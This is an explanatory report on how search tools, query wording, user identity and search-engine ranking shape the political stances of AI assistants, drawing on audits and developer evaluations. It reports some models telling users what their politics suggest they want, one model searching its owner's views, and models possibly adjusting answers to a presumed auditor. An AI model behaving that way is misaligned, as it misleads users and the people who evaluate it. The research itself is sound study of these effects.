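# How search and retrieval shape the positions AI models express

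## How a model with a search tool reaches a position

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Without outside sources, a model answers from what it learned in training, which only covers material up to some date. Most assistants now also have a search tool. A model with this tool, called a search-equipped model, can send a query to a search engine, read the results and use them in its answer. The model writes the query, which may differ from what the user typed.

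Search gives a model current facts and other people's arguments, and on a contested question the answer depends heavily on whose arguments it finds. Asked "Should the country build more nuclear power stations?", a model with a search tool may base its answer on half a dozen of the many thousands of pages on the subject. The model first decides whether to search. It then writes queries, receives a ranked list of results with short extracts, opens some of them and keeps part of the text. Finally, it writes the answer and cites some of what it read. The user, the model, the company behind the search engine and the publishers of the pages each control part of this process, and any of them can bias the answer without making any sentence in it false.

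### Stance and accuracy

An answer's stance is the side a reader or judge would say it takes on a contested question. In this report, a judge, either a person or another model, gives each answer a stance score from -1 (against) through 0 (balanced) to +1 (for). An answer that urges a country to build nuclear reactors and mentions no drawbacks would score close to +1.

An answer's accuracy is separate from its stance. Suppose one answer states that nuclear reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide while they run and produce power on windless nights. Another states that several recent projects in Europe and the United States finished years late and far over budget, and that most countries with reactors have no permanent store for the spent fuel. All of these claims are true, so a fact-checker would pass both answers, but a stance judge would put them near opposite ends of the scale. An answer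 can also give each side equal room and get half its figures wrong.

In *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search products, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured one-sidedness separately from factual support. They split each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral towards the view that the question implied. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. By that test, the "deep research" products of 2025, which search repeatedly and write long reports, were one-sided on most debate questions: 54.7% for GPT-5, 63.1% for YouChat and 94.8% for Copilot. They also checked whether the listed sources backed each statement, though a backed statement can still be inaccurate if its source is wrong.

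The percentages give little idea of how far the answers leaned. An answer with nine statements in favour of nuclear power and one against would count as two-sided, though a stance judge might well score it +0.8. An answer made up entirely of neutral statements would have a stance score of 0 but would not count as two-sided.

One-sidedness is not always a fault. If someone asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, an answer that gives half its length to doubters misleads them about the evidence. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compute their measure only on debate questions, which seems right, but somebody still has to decide which questions are open. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, took their 2,281 controversial questions from a set that language models had picked from the question site Quora. The nuclear question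 is open because it asks what a country should do, and people who agree on every figure can still disagree about how to weigh a rare accident against a warmer climate. But it includes closed questions, such as how much carbon dioxide a running reactor emits, on which "balance" would be an error.

### Deciding to search

The first decision is whether to search, and the model usually makes it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers that the model can search or not depending on the content of the prompt, and Google says the same of Gemini. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer guide for Claude, says that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly when it can draw on stable knowledge such as established facts or the fundamentals of science. The nuclear question involves both kinds of information, since construction costs change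 but the physics is stable. Developers can make Claude more or less likely to search through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's words, and ChatGPT users can override the model by selecting Search themselves.

When a model does not search, its answer is roughly the one it would give in a closed-book test, where it has no search tool or supplied documents. This happens even in products that people use as search engines. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, found signs that these products answered about one health question in nine from training instead of the web. In the summer of 2025, Zhang and colleagues found no cited website in 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's. They suggest that the products either relied on internal knowledge or applied strict rules about which sources to display, so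 a missing citation does not prove that no search took place.

### Writing the query

If the model does search, it has to choose search terms. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, reviews the results and may then send narrower queries. Google's *Introducing AI Mode in the UK* describes "query fan-out", in which the model breaks a question into subtopics and issues many queries.

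Here are three invented queries that a model might write for the nuclear question. The second and third columns are expectations about an ordinary search engine, not measurements.

| Query | Pages that match it well | Likely lean of an answer built on them |
|---|---|---|
| nuclear power expansion arguments for and against | encyclopedia entries, debate guides, policy briefings | near 0 |
| nuclear power station cost overruns delays | news of late projects, critics' reports, audit findings | against |
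| why nuclear power is essential for net zero | industry pages, opinion pieces by supporters | for |

*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) describes the common ways of estimating whether a page is relevant to a query. Older methods compare words, so a page tends to score higher the more often it contains the query's terms. Newer methods turn the query and the page into lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and score the page by the cosine of the angle between them, *q·d* / (|*q*| |*d*|), which approaches 1 as the two point the same way. Both kinds of method give higher scores to pages that resemble the query. Most pages about cost overruns criticize someone for them, so a search engine can return mostly critical pages on that topic while working as intended.

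The third query uses loaded wording, which presupposes one side's view. The second is harder to classify because it presupposes little that anyone would dispute but still asks about only one side of the issue. A model that sent both queries might retrieve a balanced set of pages, so what matters is the whole set of queries.

The search engine can do little to correct any of this. Nachimovsky and colleagues point out that it has access only to the query, with no information about how the query was constructed. If the model writes the same query for a user who asked a neutral question and a user who wanted evidence for one side, the engine cannot distinguish between them.

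With memory switched on, ChatGPT may also use what it has saved about a user when it rewrites a question as a search query. OpenAI gives the example of a vegan in San Francisco whose request for nearby restaurants becomes a search for vegan ones. A saved note that someone campaigns against a local reactor could influence a query about energy policy in the same way, but whether it would is an open question. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 searched for the views of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering some contested questions.

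"The country" is also unspecified in the question. ChatGPT estimates a general location from the user's internet address and may pass it to search providers, and developers can give Claude's search tool a city or country. Someone in France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, and someone in Germany, which closed its last ones in 2023, could therefore type the same question and get quite different pages.

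### The search layer

The search layer is everything between the model's query and the pages the model receives. It includes the engine, its index (the stored collection of pages it can return), its ranking (the order in which it returns them) and any filters.

Publishers are the first to influence what a search index contains. Search companies fill the index using crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages, and a site can ask particular crawlers to stay away through a file named robots.txt. OpenAI and Anthropic each run separate crawlers for search and for training. A site that opts out of OpenAI's search crawler will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a navigational link. Anthropic warns that blocking its search crawler may make a site less visible in results.

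If careful publishers opt out of AI crawling more often than careless ones, the search index overrepresents careless publishers before anyone types a question. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, checked the robots.txt files of several thousand news and misinformation sites against a list of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figure for reputable sites was 23%.

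This large gap affects what future models learn more directly than what today's models retrieve. The crawler that reputable sites most often block is GPTBot, which collects text for training. OpenAI treats GPTBot independently of search, so a newspaper can block it and still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

The search provider controls how results are ranked, and outsiders know little about the process. OpenAI mentions only "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information. The provider may not be the company whose name is on the assistant. In business and university workspaces, OpenAI may send ChatGPT's queries to Microsoft's Bing. Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, where web search runs on Bing. The same model can therefore use different search systems depending on which company's service a customer uses.

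Developers can add their own filters. OpenAI lets them restrict a search to up to 100 web domains or exclude up to 100. One sample in OpenAI's documentation, for a question about a diabetes drug, allows five medical and public-health sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. That list looks sensible for the question, but there is no such obvious list for nuclear power. A developer who allowed only energy ministries and reactor builders would determine much of the answer before the model ran a search.

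### Reading, writing and citing

The model now has a list of titles and extracts. Its source selection is its choice of which pages to open, rely on and cite. OpenAI's interface distinguishes between searching, opening a page and looking for something within a page. The distinction matters because an extract may include a page's main claim but none of its qualifications. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, log each step separately to distinguish a model that never opened the opposing evidence from one that opened it and still answered wrongly.

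A model may receive only part of a page it opens. It can take in a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and search results use up some of that space. Developers using OpenAI's tool can choose a low, medium or high amount of search text. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write and run a short program that filters the results first, so that only relevant material enters the window. This saves money and probably helps on most questions. But people who disagree about nuclear power also disagree about what is relevant. A filter that kept only the passages mentioning electricity prices would drop the safety and climate arguments.

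When the model then writes its response, its training matters again, because the same six pages can support several different answers. If three pages are favourable and three are critical, the model could still present either case first, hedge either one, and end with different recommendations.

A model may consult more sources than it cites. OpenAI gives developers a full list of the addresses the model consulted, and notes that it is often longer than the list of citations. Readers also see fewer sources in an answer than on a search results page. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 4.3 distinct web addresses per answer across six AI search products, compared with 10.3 for Google and Bing. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) liken this kind of selection to an editorial policy. The comparison fits the effect on readers, though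 nobody need have intended that effect.

### Fixed collections and the live web

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means answering with documents fetched for the question and given to the model. In its simplest form, software searches a fixed collection, rather than the open web, for the closest matches to the user's question and passes them to the model, which has no part in the search. *Ansari* (2026) describes an Islamic AI assistant that keeps the fixed collection but lets the model call the search tools. The model can search the Qur'an, collections of hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) and a few other bodies of text, a corpus its developers call "the boundary of assertion", and it may cite a hadith only if a search returned it.

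When a model searches a fixed collection, the choice of documents influences its stance most, and an auditor with access can inspect that choice, for example by counting the pages for and against nuclear power in a company's document store. An auditor can't make such a count for the live web, which also changes from day to day. The model also has more to do when it searches the web. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, divides their work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. A slant in either of the first two stages will affect everything the model then reads.

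A researcher who wants to compare models on the live web has to decide whose search engine to use. Native search, the service a provider builds into its own model or product, is what users actually get, which is a strong argument for testing it. But each model then comes with its own search layer, so if Claude and Gemini differ on nuclear power, the cause could be the models, the engines or both. The search records don't always help separate these causes. *Look It Up* (2025), a test of built-in search, could not report the usual measures of ranking quality because the providers' tools did not expose ranked lists of results. Anthropic's interface returns the query and each result's title and address but encrypts the text, while OpenAI's usually includes the queries.

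The alternative is a fixed index, where every model in the study uses the same search engine. The same query then returns the same pages, at least if the researcher has also frozen the collection. The models may still write different queries, and that difference is worth measuring. This setup is less realistic, because a model may have been trained with a different engine and write queries that suit that one. Nachimovsky and colleagues found that retrieval got worse when the program writing the queries and the program ranking the pages were of different types. A lean that appears with the study's engine may be weaker or absent in the product people use.

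## Tests of model stance that leave search out

Most of what researchers know about the political leanings of AI models comes from closed-book tests, in which the model answers from its training alone. These tests are also the baseline for any claim about the effect of search. If a model already favours nuclear power without search, a favourable answer with search switched on is weak evidence of the search engine's influence.

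### How the usual test works

A tester gives a model a fixed list of political questions, scores the replies and places the model on a scale. Many testers borrow questionnaires designed for people. The best known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and gives one score from economic left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. Other testers use opinion surveys to compare the model's answers with the public's.

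Scoring is simple when the model has to pick "agree" or "disagree". When it writes freely, someone or something has to judge the reply. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, had three other models rate each reply from 1 (wholly on one side) to 5 (wholly on the other) and took the majority verdict, *s*. The model's lean is the average verdict over the *N* replies that were not refusals, minus the midpoint of the scale:

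lean = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N* − 3

This runs from -2 to +2, so halving it gives a stance score between -1 and +1.

Studies usually find that models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), gave six leading models the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. All six leaned left on all three. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire, and all of them fell in a narrow region to the left of the parliament's centre.

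### What the developers test

The companies that make the models also run tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model checks the responses for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to engage without good reason.

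The grader's score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models of 2025 scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, with charged liberal questions producing more than charged conservative ones. The score doesn't show the direction of bias, so it doesn't measure stance. A model that agreed warmly with everyone would score high without leaning left or right on average.

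OpenAI excluded web search from this evaluation on the grounds that "it involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection". That is a reasonable way to isolate what the model itself contributes, but one-sided search results would show up most directly as one-sided coverage, which is one of the five things the evaluation is meant to detect. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, the great majority of which have nothing to do with politics, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political questions.

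Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. One request in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical guide to the test, a grader model then judges whether the first response is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. A model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

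In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that by September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic gives the thinking mode and system prompt used for each model but doesn't mention web search or any other tool. It also doesn't mention search in the even-handedness sections of the system cards it published for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. Search was probably off, but readers have to infer that. The omission is more of a problem in the September card, where Anthropic presents one set of results as the behaviour that consumers will meet on claude.ai, because Claude can search the web there.

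Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports separate tests of even-handedness and web searching. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. In the search test, which used more than 600 prompts about the American midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92% of prompts and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. Neither result shows how even-handed the models were after searching.

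A model can also score high on the paired test and still lean to one side. It could write equally good essays for and against nuclear power on request, yet favour one side when someone asks what the country should do. Chalkidis argues that replies to requests for one-sided texts mostly measure whether the model follows instructions. Anthropic's set also includes requests for opinions and analysis, so the criticism applies to only part of it.

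The choice of grader also matters. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same responses, and it agreed with the Claude grader on even-handedness 92% of the time. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked, while the Claude grader failed such pairs.

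### Changing the words of the question

Several studies from 2026 show how far a model's stance can move without search. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that asked the same thing in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They registered their predictions in advance and tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

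All ten models moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. Changing the vocabulary reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2% for the three closed models.

The rates behind these averages vary widely. Models reversed more often when choosing from a list of answers than when writing freely (24.0% against 9.8% for the open-weight models, and 7.3% against 1.2% for the closed ones). One closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. For free text, the open-weight models' reversal rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge model scored the answers, so the direction of the effect is better supported than the number of reversals.

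Most shifts in stance fell short of a reversal. Averaged over all ten models, answers under the two vocabularies differed by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, or 0.37 on a scale from -1 to +1. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also built political assumptions into the question, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy, and found a gap of 1.14 points, or 0.57 on the smaller scale. This second comparison is looser because the two questions make different claims, and a model can reasonably respond to each on its merits. Even in the first comparison, the paired terms are not exact synonyms. For an audit of search, it matters little whether the model was swayed or reasonably answered a slightly different question, because its stance moved either way with no search engine involved.

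Testers can introduce loaded wording without meaning to. Chalkidis compared supposedly neutral prompts made by inserting a topic into a template with prompts that a model wrote to resemble real users' messages. On climate change, template requests for information gave GPT-5.4 mini a lean of -1.63 towards urgent action, on the scale from -2 to +2, while the more natural prompts gave -0.39. The template had inserted the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which assumes a response is needed. Across 18 neutral settings, the two methods differed by 0.42 points on average, though climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total difference. The results on AI adoption were almost identical.

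### Changing who asks

A model may also respond to what it knows about the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 7,500 conversations and six AI systems. A scripted user chatted with the system for seven turns and revealed a randomly assigned political identity along the way. The user then asked a test question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. In a comparison group, the user asked the question without revealing anything first.

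GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in more than nine out of ten answers. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 6.79 for users who had revealed nothing, 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives. These averages convert to stance scores on legal abortion of +0.36, +0.68 and -0.04. A test with only anonymous users would have produced only the first score.

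The other five systems mostly declined to take a side, so their results depend heavily on how refusals are scored. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either, whereas many stance judges would give it a 0. Google's Gemma refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek refused 76% of the time and looks moderate if those refusals are scored at the midpoint, but the positions it did take ranged from an average of 0.09 for strong conservatives to 8.21 at the liberal end.

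A system that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone a balanced answer and one that agrees with each user can all have the same average stance across users. On abortion, the evidence that a system agrees with its users is strongest for GPT-5.5, because the others took a position in so few answers that their results depend on which users received one. All six systems adapted their answers to the user on the harmless question of whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five of the six held the same position for every user on climate change and Nazism.

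Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that even when a political questionnaire is anonymous, a model may infer who is likely to be sending it and adjust its answers to suit that person. When they told models that the person asking was a conservative Republican, the scores shifted a lot. If they are right, some of the left lean often reported in these tests comes from models adjusting their answers to suit a presumed researcher. But a large shift in response to an explicit label doesn't prove that models infer who is asking when there is no label.

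### Changing the instrument

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on the Political Compass Test under 300 set-ups. Most leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected their scores.

Barmettler tested eight leading models on Smartvote, the questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections, and on 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026, on which the models had to vote yes or no. Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and, for each model, calculated the correlation between a party's position and the model's agreement with it. The average correlation on Smartvote was -0.77, meaning that agreement fell steadily towards the right. On the referendums it was +0.34, with the most agreement around the centre. A model's position on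 Smartvote did not predict how it voted in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

Two of the models seemed to vote against change more than against either political side. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate. If most of the proposals had been progressive, this voting pattern would have looked conservative.

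For the referendums, each model received a summary from the official government booklet, so this half of the study was not strictly closed-book. Barmettler attributes the difference between the two halves to the referendums being concrete decisions rather than abstract statements. That is plausible, but the supplied text and the switch from four possible answers to two may also have contributed.

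Closed-book scores can still be useful for comparing models. Barmettler cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing under 2%. Phrasing can shift every model's score and still leave their ranking much the same. But a study of search compares the same model under two conditions, so a moderate shift from wording is a serious problem.

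### Why a study of search needs a closed-book arm

Suppose one user asks a search-equipped model the nuclear question in neutral words, another asks it in loaded, pro-nuclear words, and the second user gets a more favourable answer. The loaded words may have led the model to write a slanted query and find slanted pages. They may also have influenced the answer directly, as loaded wording did in the experiments by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues. Comparing the answers isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

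A closed-book arm, in which the same model gets the same two questions with search switched off, helps to separate them. The stance scores in this example are invented:

| | Neutral wording | Loaded wording | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | +0.10 | +0.45 | 0.35 |
| With search | +0.05 | +0.65 | 0.60 |

The shift of 0.60 in the second row includes the effect of wording, which can produce a shift of 0.35 on its own, as the first row shows. A researcher who ran only the second test would attribute the whole shift to search. Subtracting one row from the other gives 0.25, but this may misstate the effect of search, because a model given six articles may be less affected by the user's phrasing than a model given none. If the direct effect of wording fell to 0.10 once the model had pages to read, search would account for 0.50.

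The two arms have to match in everything else, including the version of the model. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer agreed with liberal users on abortion but still agreed with conservative ones, even though its average position stayed about the same. A baseline from an older version could therefore be wrong even if its average matched the newer one's. The arms also have to give the model the same information about the user, which is harder in a product with memory, as researchers have found with real ChatGPT accounts.

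Tests without search are still realistic, because people often get answers that a model produced without searching. Products with search don't always use it, and developers can build on the same models without adding a search tool.

A model's closed-book default, the answer it gives without searching, matters more on some subjects than on others. When Anthropic tested Claude models on the midterms with search available, the models rarely answered without searching, but the prompts asked for current facts such as who was running. A model can say whether abortion should be legal without looking anything up, so it may well search less often on that question. Yet when Timoneda's anonymous users asked it, four of the six systems never took a position. Because those four declined by default, an audit that recorded only stance would have no baseline to compare with their answers after a search.

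## Audits of search engines

A search-equipped model works from what a search engine returns, and researchers were measuring political slant in search results long before models began to read them. Their audits show roughly how slanted a list of results can be before a model selects or summarizes anything. People disagree about what an unslanted list would contain, which complicates audits of both search engines and models.

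### Collecting the results

Some researchers recruit volunteers who install a browser extension that saves the results pages they see. This records real searches, but volunteers search for different things, so differences in their results may come from their queries rather than the engine. Other researchers use bots, programs that operate a browser much as a person would. Bots can send the same query at the same moment from many places, but the researcher has to guess what people would type.

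In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues used bots to audit Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election and again before that year's US presidential election. For every query, each bot opened a fresh browser, typed at a human pace and scrolled down the page. Residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections, made the bots appear to be in five European countries and 15 American counties.

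The bots collected 4,358 first pages of results, but they used only six queries about the European election, plus translations, and twelve about the American one. Bots that send the same query at the same time get almost the same page, so the thousands of pages may contain only a few dozen independent observations. Damião and colleagues accounted for this by averaging over duplicate bots and running their main tests on queries instead of pages.

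*Search engines in polarized media environment* (Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues, 2025) draws on far more material, 305,901 results collected from Google and Bing between June and November 2024. It too uses about a dozen queries, such as "donald trump" and "elections kamala harris". Its statistical models allow for differences between bots but not between queries, so the margins of error understate how much the findings might change with other queries about the same candidates.

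### Scoring the results

Reading every page would take too long, so most audits score each outlet and apply that score to everything it publishes. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, based their scores on the links that registered American voters shared on Twitter. If *r* is the fraction of Republicans who shared a link to a site and *d* the fraction of Democrats, the score amounts to

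score = (*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*)

Scores range from -1 for a site that only Democrats shared to +1 for one that only Republicans shared. A site shared by 3% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats scores +0.5. Robertson and colleagues left out sites with fewer than 50 shares.

Members of the same group used these scores again in a 2023 *Nature* study. The earlier version, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022), gives the New York Times a score of -0.26, MSNBC -0.62 and Fox News +0.61. A newer set of scores covers more than 129,000 sites. Yang (2025) used these newer scores in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* to classify the outlets that AI products cite, counting those below -0.33 as left-leaning and those above +0.33 as right-leaning.

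Makhortykh and colleagues instead took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that sorts outlets into categories from extreme left to extreme right. They merged all the left-leaning categories into one and all the right-leaning categories into another. The New York Times counts as left-leaning under this method, but its score of -0.26 would put it in the centre under Yang's cut-offs.

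Choices like this one may explain some of the disagreement between audits. Stanford News describes an earlier audit of Google searches for election candidates in which Metaxa and colleagues found mostly centrist sources, "offset slightly by center-left news outlets", and no bias for either party. The same results might have looked quite different if the researchers had counted every centre-left outlet as left-leaning.

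### Separating the ranking from the material

If a page of results leans left, the engine may have put left-leaning items first, or left-leaning authors may have written most of what there was to find. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, devised a way to tell these apart. They start with the input bias, the average score of all *n* items relevant to a query:

input bias = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

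This is the slant a user would see on average if the engine picked relevant items at random. The output bias is the slant of the ranked list, with extra weight on the top because people look at the first results more and trust them more. To calculate it, take the average score of the first result, then of the first two, then of the first three, and so on down to rank *r*. With the scores now in ranked order, the running mean at rank *i* is

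*B*(*i*) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ᵢ) / *i*

and the output bias is the average of these running means:

output bias = (*B*(1) + *B*(2) + … + *B*(*r*)) / *r*

The ranking bias is the output bias minus the input bias. In the following invented example, an engine returns the same five items in two different orders.

| Rank | Score | Running mean | Score, order reversed | Running mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
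| 1 | +1 | +1.00 | -1 | -1.00 |
| 2 | +1 | +1.00 | -1 | -1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.67 | 0 | -0.67 |
| 4 | -1 | +0.25 | +1 | -0.25 |
| 5 | -1 | 0.00 | +1 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0 | +0.58 | 0 | -0.58 |

If these five are the only relevant items, the input bias is 0 and the whole output bias of +0.58 or -0.58 comes from the ranking. The formula gives the top result 46% of the total weight and the fifth result 4%. These weights may be reasonable for a person skimming a page, but a model that reads all five items in full might weight them more equally. The output bias would then overstate the effect of the order.

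Kulshrestha and colleagues applied the method to Twitter during a week in December 2015 when both American parties held presidential debates. Twitter was a convenient place to start because they could collect both the input and the output of its search. The input was more than 8.2 million tweets containing any of 25 queries, and the output was Twitter's top 20 results for each query, saved every ten minutes. They gave each tweet its author's score, which they estimated from the accounts the author followed. On their scale, +1 is Democratic and -1 Republican, the reverse of the outlet scores above.

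In searches for the three Democratic candidates, the input bias averaged +0.38 and the ranking added 0.14. In searches for the 14 Republicans, the input bias averaged +0.07, slightly Democratic, but the ranking shifted the results by -0.18, making them slightly Republican. The largest shift was for Lindsey Graham, from +0.07 to -0.45. When Kulshrestha and colleagues sorted the tweets by number of retweets instead, they got much the same ranking bias, so the popularity of individual tweets probably explains most of it.

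Small changes in the query also changed the bias of the results. "Republican debate" and "rep debate" refer to the same event, yet the output bias was +0.53 for the first and +0.31 for the second. The input bias was +0.27 and +0.40 respectively, with higher scores being more Democratic, so the ranking made the first list more Democratic and the second less so. Neither query contains loaded wording, so a model could change the slant of its sources just by abbreviating a word.

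On the web, outsiders can't calculate the input bias, because they can't see everything in the index that is relevant to a query. Many engines also score pages directly, without first assembling a set of relevant ones. Kulshrestha and colleagues suggest comparing the output of two engines instead, assuming that both draw on similar collections. *Search bias quantification* (Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, compared Google with Twitter search. Google's results were more favourable to the candidates, mainly because they included the candidates' own websites and social media profiles.

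A 2018 audit by Robertson and colleagues compared the rank-weighted average political lean of each Google results page with its unweighted average, using pages from 187 volunteers. Results near the bottom leaned further left than those near the top, so Google's ordering moved the weighted average to the right. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of Google's choice of which pages to include. That choice may matter more than the ordering for a model that reads several results.

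### What people see and what they choose

Many people have worried that search engines show partisans what they already believe. Robertson and colleagues tested this in their *Nature* study by recording which news outlets Google showed volunteers, which results they followed and which news sites they visited overall. The study collected search results from 276 people around the 2018 US elections and 459 around the 2020 elections.

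On the scale from -1 to +1, the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats in the results Google showed them was 0.062 in 2018 and 0.037 in 2020. The gap was 0.106 and 0.096 in the results they followed, and 0.206 and 0.134 in everything they visited. The 2020 gap in what Google showed is only slightly larger than the difference between the Washington Post's score and the New York Times's.

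Differences in what people typed, along with their age and other characteristics, explained much of the small gap in what Google showed. Christo Wilson, a co-author of the study, told Tanner Stening of Northeastern University's news service that his group had looked for strong personalization by party since 2013 and never found it.

The study is good evidence against the idea that Google shows Republicans and Democrats different versions of the news, at least among a few hundred American volunteers. It is weaker evidence about whether the results lean overall, because the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' results would be zero even if Google showed everyone the same left-leaning page.

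Participants in the study wrote their own queries and picked which results to open, and these choices differed between the two parties more than Google's rankings did. When someone asks a search-equipped model, the model writes the queries and picks the results. Google's similar treatment of partisans is therefore only mildly reassuring about AI search, because much depends on whether the model writes different queries and picks different pages for different users.

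### Two audits of one election

Before the 2024 US election, Makhortykh and colleagues found that Google and Bing favoured left-leaning media. About half of the news outlets in the results leaned left, while 15% to 35% leaned right. Among the ten outlets that appeared most often, only Fox News leaned right.

The partisan mix of news sources varied with the candidate named in the query. In Bing's monthly results, an estimated 61.2% of news sources leaned left for queries about Democrats and 52.5% for queries about Republicans. In the ordinary results of both Bing and Google, the odds of a right-leaning source were about 1.5 times as high for queries about Republicans as for neutral queries. In the block of news stories that Google placed above its ordinary results, the odds were about three times as high. Outlets that write a lot about a candidate are more likely to match a query containing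 that candidate's name.

Location made little difference, usually a few percentage points. Time had little effect on the ordinary results but a large effect on Google's news block. On 3 November, the share of left-leaning sources in the block was 13.5 points higher for Democratic queries than for Republican ones. A day later, it was 17.8 points lower. Two studies that each tested a model on only one of those days could have reached opposite conclusions.

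Damião and colleagues audited Google and three other search engines before the same election and found nearly the opposite. They classified political issues by how many Republican and Democratic voters called them important in two surveys. Of the Google results that mentioned an issue, 83% concerned one that mattered more to Republicans. The figure fell to 62% when they left out the economy, which matters a great deal to both parties. The other three engines were more balanced.

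Both findings can be true because Makhortykh and colleagues scored the publisher, while Damião and colleagues scored the subject. A CNN report on immigration would count as left-leaning in the first audit and as Republican-leaning in the second. Both teams note that they did not measure whether a report was favorable to Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

Damião and colleagues also put similar questions to two AI systems, Microsoft's Copilot with web access and ChatGPT without it, and collected 205 answers across the two elections. For the American election, Copilot's mix of issues closely resembled that of Microsoft's Bing, as one would expect if an assistant's answers follow its search results. This resemblance is only suggestive, because the two systems together gave only 77 answers about that election, and ChatGPT differed from Copilot in its model as well as in having no search.

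### What an outlet's score leaves out

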